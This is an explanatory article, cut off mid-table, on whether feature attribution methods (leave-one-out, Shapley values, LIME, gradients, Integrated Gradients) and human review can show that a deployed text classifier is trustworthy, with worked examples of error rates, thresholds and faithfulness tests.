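# Can feature attribution and human review establish that a deployed text classifier is trustworthy?

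## What a deployed text classifier does, and what trusting it would require

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a category, such as "spam", "breaks the rules" or "urgent". Companies run these models on more messages than their staff could read, and the results matter to the people who wrote the messages. So whoever runs a classifier eventually has to persuade someone, such as a regulator, a customer or their own management, that relying on it is reasonable. The usual evidence is scores showing which words drove a decision, tests on a sample that people have labelled, and human review of decisions while the system runs. The strength of that evidence depends on what the classifier does with a text and what "trustworthy" means.

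### From a text to a decision

Most classifiers begin by computing a number. The simplest kind stores a weight for every word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words in the message to get a total, *z*. A neural network computes *z* from the text as a whole, so "kill" can count one way in "kill the process" and another way in "kill him". Either way, a standard formula, the logistic function, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

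score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2.8 gives 0.94, and a total of 4.5 gives 0.99.

The score settles nothing by itself. Somebody has to pick a threshold, and the software then flags every text that scores at or above it. Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026), in *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, show how much hangs on that choice. Their classifier, in commercial use, predicts whether a phone carrier will flag an outgoing text message as spam. They ran it on 10,000 messages that carriers had flagged and 10,000 that carriers had delivered, and moved the threshold:

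| Threshold | Spam caught | Spam missed | Delivered messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9,256 | 744 | 2,972 |
| 0.55 (in use) | 9,088 | 912 | 2,584 |
| 0.80 | 5,708 | 4,292 | 1,024 |

Every row uses the same model. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.80 lets through 1,560 more legitimate messages and 3,380 more spam messages. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which can't be determined from the model.

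The choice of threshold affects how many cases a classifier finds, and 0.5 is not a neutral setting. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), the main system at a threshold of 0.5 found 39% fewer mentions of values than the reference labels contained. With a threshold tuned for macro-F1, a common measure that balances missed cases against false ones, the same system found 28% more than the labels contained. A classifier's score is also not necessarily a probability. Among the text messages that Zeynalov and Mammadli's model scored between 0.4 and 0.5, only 23% were spam.

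Operators choose separately what happens to a flagged text. The software can delete it, block it before anyone receives it, or route it to a person or another system. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen kinds of harm, plus an overall "flagged" field. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Some operators deliberately leave the middle of the range undecided. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial risk-control model with a "gray" class for unclear cases. The operators leave those cases to the older decision system because no useful threshold exists for that class.

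### Where classifiers run in 2026

Content moderation is the most familiar use. Platforms run classifiers over posts and comments, and Meta has been moving its moderation towards AI. Smaller services tend to rent a model from another company, which makes them dependent on that company's plans. For example, Perspective API, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, stops working after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Whether a post is a violation depends on the rules being applied, and Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that the same expression can call for different decisions under different policies and in different communities.

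AI companies also put classifiers around their own models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have been able to request moderation scores for both the prompt and the generated answer in a single call since June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sits behind classifiers that detect requests in risky areas of biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in this field could be catastrophic, whereas a moderation team might well consider a classifier with the same error rates broken.

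Triage means sorting by urgency or destination, as when a help desk sends a complaint to the right queue. The right answer can depend on a single clause in the text. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, tested models on an incident policy under which a failure that blocks a core task for all users, without data loss, gets severity 3 if there is no workaround and severity 1 if there is one.

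The newest use of text classifiers is inside software agents, programs in which an AI model works through a task in many steps. Many steps are small decisions, such as which tool to call or whether a request needs a human. To save time, developers increasingly give these decisions to small decision models, which return only an option from a list, a yes-or-no probability or a grade instead of writing text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) estimates that choosing tools over a 20-step task takes about 10 seconds with a large language model and 0.6 seconds with a decision model. The large model can still take over when the small one's confidence falls below a threshold. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on October 22, 2026, and by November Delaunay had audited seven openly available decision models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*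 (2026).

A correctly formatted answer is easy to mistake for a correct one, especially when a program acts on it before anyone reads it. Zhang and Qi tested eleven configurations on 1,000 cases. Ten of them returned a valid output every time, but their accuracy ranged from 78.2% to 97.1%.

### A million messages a day

Consider an invented service that receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its classifier flags 12,000 messages, and 8,000 of those are real violations. Subtraction fills in the rest:

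| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 986,000 | 988,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures come out of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all messages that break the rules: 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break the rules: 8,000 / 12,000 = 66.7%.
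- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the classifier flags anyway: 4,000 / 990,000 = 0.40%.

The last figure, though small, means that the classifier in the example wrongly flags 4,000 innocent messages a day, a third of everything it flags. It also misses 20% of violations. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, uses "over-moderation" for a high false-positive rate, which silences legitimate speech, and "under-moderation" for a high rate of missed violations, which leaves people exposed to abuse.

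Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is (8,000 + 986,000) / 1,000,000 = 99.4%. A program that never flagged anything would still reach 99.0%, since 99% of the messages are fine. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed violations from wrongly flagged messages, so two classifiers can have the same accuracy even when users would immediately notice the difference between them. A classifier that flags 4,000 messages, all true violations, misses the other 6,000 violations and has 40% recall. One that catches all 10,000 violations but wrongly flags 6,000 innocent messages has 100% recall. Both make 6,000 mistakes in a million messages, so both are 99.4% accurate.

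Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that it moves with prevalence even when the classifier stays exactly as it was. Write *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Flagged violations make up a share *pr* of all messages and flagged innocent messages a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With the example's numbers, this gives a precision of 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.004), or 66.7%, as before. If violations become ten times rarer, at 0.1% of messages, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision drops to 16.5%. On a test set that is half violations, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%.

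This is more than an arithmetical curiosity, because test sets often are half and half. The spam classifier in the earlier table has a precision of 77.9% at its working threshold, on a set that is 50% spam. If it kept the same recall and false-positive rate on traffic containing 1% spam, its precision would be about 3.4%, and some 28 of every 29 flagged messages would be legitimate. (The company's real traffic is nothing like that clean: among the messages that carriers either flagged or delivered over about three months, 41.8% were spam.)

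The example also assumes that somebody knows all four counts. A real service can estimate precision by reviewing its 12,000 flagged messages, but the 2,000 missed violations are scattered among 988,000 messages that nobody had any reason to open, about one in every 494. To estimate recall, people have to read messages drawn at random from the whole stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports doing this for the social network Bluesky. Precision was 0.837 among posts that the moderation service had labelled as harmful, but recall was 0.222 on a random sample of the stream, which checking only the labelled posts would not have revealed.

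### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether the head of moderation at the invented service trusts the classifier is a separate question from whether the classifier is trustworthy, and either can be true without the other. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) build on this distinction in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, a person trusts a model when the person believes it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The contract is whatever behaviour the person is counting on, and Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI model should make it explicit. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, so a model can be trustworthy only for particular purposes.

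Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one could test this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If engineers quietly replaced a classifier that caught 8,000 violations a day with one that caught 4,000, and the head of moderation stayed just as confident, then that confidence had not depended on the classifier's ability to catch violations. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of trust that comes from a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but this trust would remain even if the model became useless.

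Unwarranted trust can still turn out well. Someone who trusts a good classifier because its dashboard looks good will not be let down as long as the classifier stays good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate, meaning that it matches what the system can do, without being warranted. But a person whose trust is unwarranted gets no warning from it when the classifier's performance changes.

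Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands how the model actually reaches its answers and finds that this matches their idea of how it should, for example that no decision should depend on the number of commas in a text. An explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about the model does not warrant intrinsic trust, and neither does an accurate one shown to somebody with no idea what good reasoning on the task would look like. Trust is extrinsic when it is based on the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. This amounts to trusting the evaluation, and it is only as good as the match between the cases in the evaluation and the cases still to come.

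### A claim that evidence could support or refute

"Our classifier is trustworthy" names no contract, so no evidence could count against it. For the invented service, a version with a contract might run like this:

> The classifier has, with 95% confidence, a recall of at least 75% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% on all messages the service receives in March, and separately on those in each of its five largest languages. It also reaches its decisions for acceptable reasons.

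The limits depend on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and Anthropic's biology classifiers show how much that judgement can change them. At least two limits are needed, because a classifier can meet a limit on recall alone by flagging everything, and a limit on false positives alone by flagging nothing. The limits also have to apply at the threshold in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one figure for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and each figure summarises precision and recall across all possible thresholds. These figures are useful for comparing models, but a service that uses one threshold cannot work out its own error rates from them.

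Naming the population specifies which texts the error rates describe. It also implicitly specifies the rules, because a message counts as a violation only according to a reference label, the human judgement treated as the right answer. Rates for subgroups need to be reported separately because an average can completely hide failures in a subgroup. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 violations are in one of the smaller of the five languages. With an overall recall of 80%, the classifier misses 2,000 violations, which could include all 500 in that language.

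The period matters because both the messages and the model change. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a threshold that met the limits in March may fail them in June even if the customer changes nothing. The confidence level matters because people label a sample rather than all of the million messages a day, and a sample can, by chance, make the classifier look better than it is. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of samples.

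Whether a classifier decides for acceptable reasons matters even if its error rates hold, partly because those rates describe only the texts someone measured. A classifier that has learned a shortcut, a pattern that happened to predict the label in its training data but should not decide the case, may do well until the pattern stops holding. The reasons also matter to the people affected. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Someone who loses a post for that reason still has a complaint, even if the service's average error rate is low.

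Feature attribution scores each word of a message by its contribution to the model's output, and people offer it as evidence for the clause about reasons. In an audit, annotators label a sample of messages drawn for that purpose. The audit is meant to support the claimed error rates, for the whole population and for each subgroup, at the stated confidence. In live review, people check individual decisions, including appealed ones, while the classifier is in use. This is meant to catch mistakes and show whether performance holds through the stated period.

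## How attribution methods score the words of a text

A classifier that adds up stored word weights needs little explanation. If "winner" has a weight of 1.5, it adds 1.5 to the total *z* in every message that contains it. A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Attribution methods instead score the words in one message at a time, either by removing words and running the classifier again or by calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word.

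A small example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a message contains two words, A and B, such as two slang names for the same drug, and either one is enough for the classifier to flag the message. The rest of the message is harmless and stays in place.

| Words present | Classifier's probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.95 |

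In the formulas below, *F* is the set of words to be scored, *M* is the number of words in *F*, and *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set *S* remain. Here *v*(*F*) is 0.95, and *v*(∅), the output with both words removed, is 0.10.

### Removing one word

Leave-one-out deletes a single word and records the drop in the output:

LOO(i) = v(F) − v(F without i)

Words A and B each get a score of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The method runs the classifier *M* + 1 times, once on the full text and once for each deletion.

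In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this idea to neural text classifiers. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, so their version only works on labelled texts. Delaunay uses the probability of whichever answer the model chose, which needs no label. Scores can be negative, which in Li and colleagues' version means that the model does better without the word. For example, "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive film review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

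### Averaging over all the orders

Going by scores of 0.05, neither A nor B matters much, yet deleting both brings the probability down from 0.95 to 0.10. Shapley values avoid this problem by also counting what a word adds when other words are missing. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a family of attribution methods. The score of word *i* is

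φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum (Σ) runs over every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is a weight. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), explains the weight as the probability that exactly the words in *S* arrive before *i* when all the words arrive in random order. The second bracket is the amount that word *i* adds to the output when it joins the words in *S*. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a word adds over all possible orders of arrival.

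Two words have only two possible orders. If A comes first, it raises the probability by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. If it comes second, it adds 0.05. A's score is the average, 0.425, and B's score is the same.

Both 0.05 and 0.425 are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word and changing nothing else. The probability would fall by 0.05, and the message would probably still be flagged. The Shapley value divides credit between the words. Together they raised the probability by 0.85, and since they play identical parts, each gets half. A reader who takes 0.425 as the effect of deleting A would expect the probability to fall to 0.525, when it would really be 0.90. It would also be wrong to conclude from the two scores of 0.05 that the classifier hardly used these words.

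Lundberg and Lee prove that, once *v* is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and a starting value must add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the input must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of the other features. The theorem doesn't determine *v*, and choosing it for text requires deciding what it means for a word to be absent.

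The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every subset of the text's words. A text of *M* words has 2^*M* subsets, which is about a million for 20 words and 1.1 trillion for 40.

### Learning from random deletions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes do with a sample of the possible deletions. It works in four steps:

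1. Make *N* versions of the message, each with a random selection of its words. Record each version as a row of switches *b* = (*b*₁, …, *b*_M), where 1 means that the word is still there and 0 that it is gone.
2. Run the classifier on every version to get the outputs *v*(*b*).
3. Give each version a weight π(*b*) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ is a width that the user sets. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which grows as more words disappear.
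4. Find the straight-line formula *g*(*b*) = φ₀ + φ₁*b*₁ + … + φ_M*b*_M that best matches the outputs, by minimising the sum of π(*b*) × [*v*(*b*) − *g*(*b*)]² over all versions. Each φ is the score of one word, and φ₀ is the predicted output with all of them gone.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to *K* words so that people can read it. The method runs the classifier *N* times, and they set *N* to 5,000 in a timing example.

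The scores depend heavily on the width σ. In the two-word example, if the distance to the version with neither word is set at 1, fitting the line to all four versions gives each word a score of 0.08 when σ is 0.5 and 0.32 when σ is 1. When σ is very small, the version with neither word gets almost no weight, so the scores approach leave-one-out's 0.05. They approach 0.425 as σ grows and the weights of the four versions become equal.

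Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes the same kind of fit produce Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, replaces LIME's weights with

π(b) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |b|) × |b| × (M − |b|) ]

where |*b*| is the number of words kept and C(*M*, |*b*|) is the number of ways to choose that many words out of *M*. In a ten-word message, a version with one word or with nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a version with five words gets 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and to the empty one, which in practice means that the line has to match both of those outputs exactly. LIME's weights, by contrast, only fall as the text gets shorter, and Lundberg and Lee point out that its authors chose them by rule of thumb.

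KernelSHAP is exact only if it uses every subset of a text's words, so it too relies on a sample for longer texts. Delaunay sampled up to 512 versions of each text, enough to cover every subset when a message has nine words or fewer. On one set of texts, a complete explanation took 13 to 54 seconds with the five faster decision models and 290 seconds with a slower one.

The invented moderation service flags 12,000 messages a day. If each has 40 words, explaining them all by leave-one-out takes 492,000 extra runs of the classifier. LIME with 5,000 samples per message takes 60 million, which is sixty times the number of messages the service receives.

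### Using the gradient

Someone with access to the network's internals can score words without deleting any. The network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers *x*_i. The gradient ∇_i *f*(*x*) is a list of the same length that gives the rate at which the output *f* changes with each of those numbers. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network produce the gradients for every word. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) uses the absolute value of each number in the gradient to measure how sensitive the decision is to that part of the embedding.

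The gradient is still a whole list per word, and people reduce it to one number in different ways. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list several that researchers have used: the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm), the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), and the plain mean. Another option, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

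score(i) = ∇_i f(x) · x_i

For a toy embedding of (1, 2) with a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the gradient's L1 norm is 0.7, its L2 norm is 0.5 and its mean is −0.05. Gradient times input gives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which marks the word as evidence against the category. The two norms can't be negative, so they show that a word matters but not in which direction. The methods can also disagree on real models. In a film review shown by Bastings and colleagues, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score of any word from the L2 norm and the lowest from gradient times input and LIME.

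Gradients can also miss an input's contribution, because they measure only how the output responds to small changes around the input's current value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input receives an attribution of zero even though the output depends entirely on it.

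The two words show a milder form of this. Imagine a dial for each word that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the probability varies smoothly between the four known values:

f(a, b) = 0.10 + 0.80a + 0.80b − 0.75ab

With both dials at 1, the slope for either word is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. Gradient times input gives the same scores as leave-one-out because both methods measure only how the classifier's output changes near the complete message.

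### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and average the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual text:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

Here *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline, and *i* indexes the numbers in the embeddings. The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the expression in square brackets is the gradient at that point on the line. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. For the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

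In the two-word example, both dials move from 0 to 1 together. The slope for each word is 0.80 − 0.75α, which averages 0.425, the same as the Shapley value. But the two methods can give different results. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which is always the smaller one along the line. The Shapley calculation gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

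Software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* points on the line, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Gradient times input is the version with a single point and an all-zero baseline.

| Method | Score for A and for B | Runs for a 40-word message |
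|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.05 | 41 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.425 | about 1.1 trillion |
| LIME | 0.08 (σ = 0.5) or 0.32 (σ = 1) | set by the user, e.g. 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.425 | set by the user, e.g. 512 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 1, with a backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | usually 20 to 300, each with a backward pass |

### Attention weights

Many language models use attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each position in the text when it processes another. These weights can be displayed as word scores without extra computation, but researchers dispute whether they explain a decision. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions, which makes it hard to call any one set the explanation. Other researchers reply that attention can still be one plausible explanation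 among several. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a word can also influence the output through other parts of the network, so attention alone is an incomplete explanation.

### Completeness and linearity

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two mathematical properties that are often cited in favor of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

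A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline (or the average output, if the baseline is a collection of texts). In the example, that difference is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which 0.425 + 0.425 matches. Leave-one-out's scores add up to only 0.10. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is split between the words, so a method that gave A 0.85 and B 0 would also match it.

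Linearity concerns models that are sums of simpler parts. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version, if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if a service averages two classifiers, and "winner" scores 0.30 in one and 0.10 in the other, the word must score 0.20 in the averaged model. In Bilodeau and colleagues' version, the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

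For the classifier that adds up word weights, a method that is both complete and linear must return exactly the stored weights when it explains the total *z* against a baseline with no words. Leave-one-out also returns them. The methods give different scores when words interact, as A and B do, and much of the reason for using a neural network is that it can model such interactions.

### Choices that change the scores

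After picking a method, a user still has to decide exactly how to compute the scores. Bastings and colleagues count six variants of the plain gradient, two of gradient times input and eight of Integrated Gradients. Software usually comes with defaults, so a user can make most of these choices without noticing.

One choice is how to remove a word. Deleting it shifts the words after it, while replacing it with a mask symbol keeps them in position. Delaunay prefers deletion because it keeps the text more natural and because some models were trained without a mask symbol. Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead averages the model's predictions over the values the missing features might have had. The choice of method can change *v*. Suppose the mask symbols themselves raise the classifier's output from 0.10 to 0.40 when both words are masked, and the other outputs stay the same. Each word's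 Shapley value then drops from 0.425 to 0.275, while its leave-one-out score stays at 0.05.

For Integrated Gradients, the corresponding choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text. No actual message has such embeddings, but they argue that zero can reasonably represent unimportance because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Others use the average embedding or the embedding of a mask symbol. If the baseline is instead a message that already contains A, then A gets 0 and B gets 0.05, since adding B is the only change. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

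Gradient times input also has a hidden baseline, because its scores depend on where zero lies in the embedding space. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes a text classifier whose default zero point was the first word in its dictionary. The researchers moved the zero point to the average embedding before calculating scores.

The output to explain can be the probability or the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which for a classifier with a logistic output is the total *z*. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) defines gradient scores from both the class probability and the raw class score. When the probability is near 0 or 1, large changes in log-odds barely change it. In Delaunay's example, a deletion lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. For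 words A and B, the leave-one-out score in log-odds is 0.75 and the Shapley value is 2.57. The leave-one-out score is therefore 29% of the Shapley value, compared with 12% when the output is a probability.

Users also decide what counts as a word. Models split text into pieces, and Delaunay notes that a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" often becomes several. Scores for pieces are not comparable with scores for whole words, and grouping can change the scores completely. If A and B are adjacent and the user treats them as one phrase, leave-one-out gives the phrase a score of 0.85.

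Finally, the scores from LIME and sampled KernelSHAP depend on which random versions of the text the methods draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, and a second run can produce somewhat different scores for the same message. More samples reduce the variation but require more runs of the classifier. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the number of samples and the random seed, along with the baseline, the method of removal and the other choices above. They also argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both were run with the same choices.

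### What the scores describe

Every attribution method produces scores that apply to one text and one version of one model. If the supplier updates the model, the old scores describe a classifier that is no longer in use.

The scores don't measure the classifier's error rate. Apart from Li and colleagues' version of leave-one-out, none of these calculations uses a reference label, so they run the same way whether the decision was right or wrong. The invented service would get word scores for the 4,000 innocent messages it flags each day as well as for the 8,000 real violations.

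A word's score in one message also need not hold in another. Word A scores 0.05 by one method and 0.425 by the other in a message that also contains B, but it would score 0.80 by both methods if B were removed. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that features that matter for one prediction may not matter for the model overall, and vice versa.

A high score also doesn't explain why a word affected the output. Suppose "black" gets the top score in a post flagged as hate speech. The head of moderation learns that the word raised the output for this post, under the chosen definition of absence. The classifier may have responded to the name of a social group, as it would wherever that name appears, or to an insulting phrase that contains the word. Only the second would be an acceptable ground for removing the post. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their own method does not address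 interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

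## Testing attribution scores against rules planted in the model

Word scores are evidence of how a classifier makes its decisions only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no correct answer to compare the scores with. The head of moderation needs attribution because nobody knows which words the classifier relied on.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a model for detecting cancer in X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital is a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images, so the model can do well by detecting the stamp. Anyone who suspected this could compare the model's predictions with and without the stamp, but people use attribution mostly to find patterns they haven't thought of.

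Text has patterns like this too. Bastings and colleagues cite research in which BERT, a widely used language model from Google, learned to ignore most of a film review if it contained a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

Because the words a model relies on are usually unknown, researchers often test attribution scores against the words people say matter. *ERASER* (2019) is a collection of text datasets in which annotators marked the evidence for each label. But a model and a person can reach the same answer by different routes, so a match between the scores and the marked words shows only that the scores are plausible. Sarpong and Commey report that attribution methods that do well on measures of the model's own behaviour often miss the words people marked. Conversely, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the words people marked do not necessarily do well on those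 measures.

### Removing the top words

The measures in question are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which ERASER helped to make standard. Both start from the ranking that an attribution method produces. In the version that Delaunay uses, *s* is the text and *p* is the probability of the category that the classifier chose for the full text:

comprehensiveness = average over k of [ p(s) − p(s without its top k words) ]

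sufficiency = average over k of [ p(s) − p(only the top k words of s) ]

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the probability falls sharply when its top *k* words are removed, and low sufficiency, because the probability changes little when only those words are kept. Delaunay sets *k* to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, rounded up. For a 40-word message, that is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 words.

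Words A and B, the two slang names from the earlier example, show why both measures are necessary. Both appear in a 40-word message whose other words have no effect. Either word is enough for the original classifier. A second classifier needs both, returning 0.95 if both are present and 0.10 otherwise. Two attribution methods rank A first, but one ranks B second and the other ranks it thirtieth, outside the top 20.

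| Ranking | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | comprehensiveness 0.69, sufficiency 0.01 | comprehensiveness 0.85, sufficiency 0.17 |
| A first, B thirtieth | comprehensiveness 0.05, sufficiency 0.05 | comprehensiveness 0.85, sufficiency 0.85 |

Missing B barely changes the second method's sufficiency score when either word is enough, and doesn't change its comprehensiveness score at all when the classifier needs both words.

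These figures depend on the classifier treating a fragment of one or two words as it treats a whole message. There is little reason to expect that, since it learned from whole messages. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes this the central objection to such tests. When words are removed, the probability may fall because an important word is gone, or only because the remaining text is unlike the messages the classifier learned from.

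In Delaunay's results, comprehensiveness depends heavily on how words are removed. On a task where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, deleting words in random order gave a score of 0.195. Replacing the same words with a mask symbol raised it to 0.297, although a random order contains no information about the model. The best ranking's score fell from 0.664 to 0.598 with the same change, so its lead over the random order shrank by about a third.

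Some researchers use "soft" versions of the measures to avoid cutting out whole words. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes these versions as randomly blanking out some of the numbers in each word's embedding. For sufficiency, the chance of keeping a number equals the word's importance score, and for comprehensiveness it equals one minus that score. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies both the hard and soft versions to hate-speech classifiers. The soft versions change the input less, but they still give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as a word with half its embedding missing.

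*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that researchers use sufficiency to rank methods against each other, but that the meaning of a high or low value on its own is unclear. Its experiments suggest that sufficiency mainly captures the effect of the words outside the highlights. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), doubts that faithfulness measures are consistent with one another. Comprehensiveness is also somewhat circular as a test of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out's top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the probability most, so no other method can beat it on comprehensiveness at *k* = 1.

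### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues took a different approach in 2021. They trained models that had to rely on particular words, and then checked whether attribution methods found those words. The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single token (a word or piece of a word) that determines the label.
2. Take a real dataset and add copies of some of its texts with the shortcut inserted and the label that it dictates. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
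3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Run both on the new test set. The first should be right nearly every time and the second only half the time, since nothing but the shortcut predicts the label.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens for the first model.
6. Count how many of the top-ranked tokens are the planted ones.

The experiments used two invented tokens, #0 and #1, which did not occur in the original data, and tested three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. In the token-in-context shortcut, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both appear in the text and the one that comes first determines the label. The texts were short film reviews of about 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long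 (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time.

The models trained on mixed data learned the planted rules, and each got at least 99.7% of the shortcut test set right, compared with 50% for the models trained on the original data. On the ordinary test sets, the mixed-data models lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. A team that tested only on ordinary reviews would therefore have seen almost nothing wrong with a model whose predictions followed #0 and #1 almost every time.

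The attribution results varied widely. The table gives precision on the short reviews, meaning the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. When a review has one planted token, a random pick would find it about 5% of the time.

| Method | LSTM: single / in context / ordered pair | BERT: single / in context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
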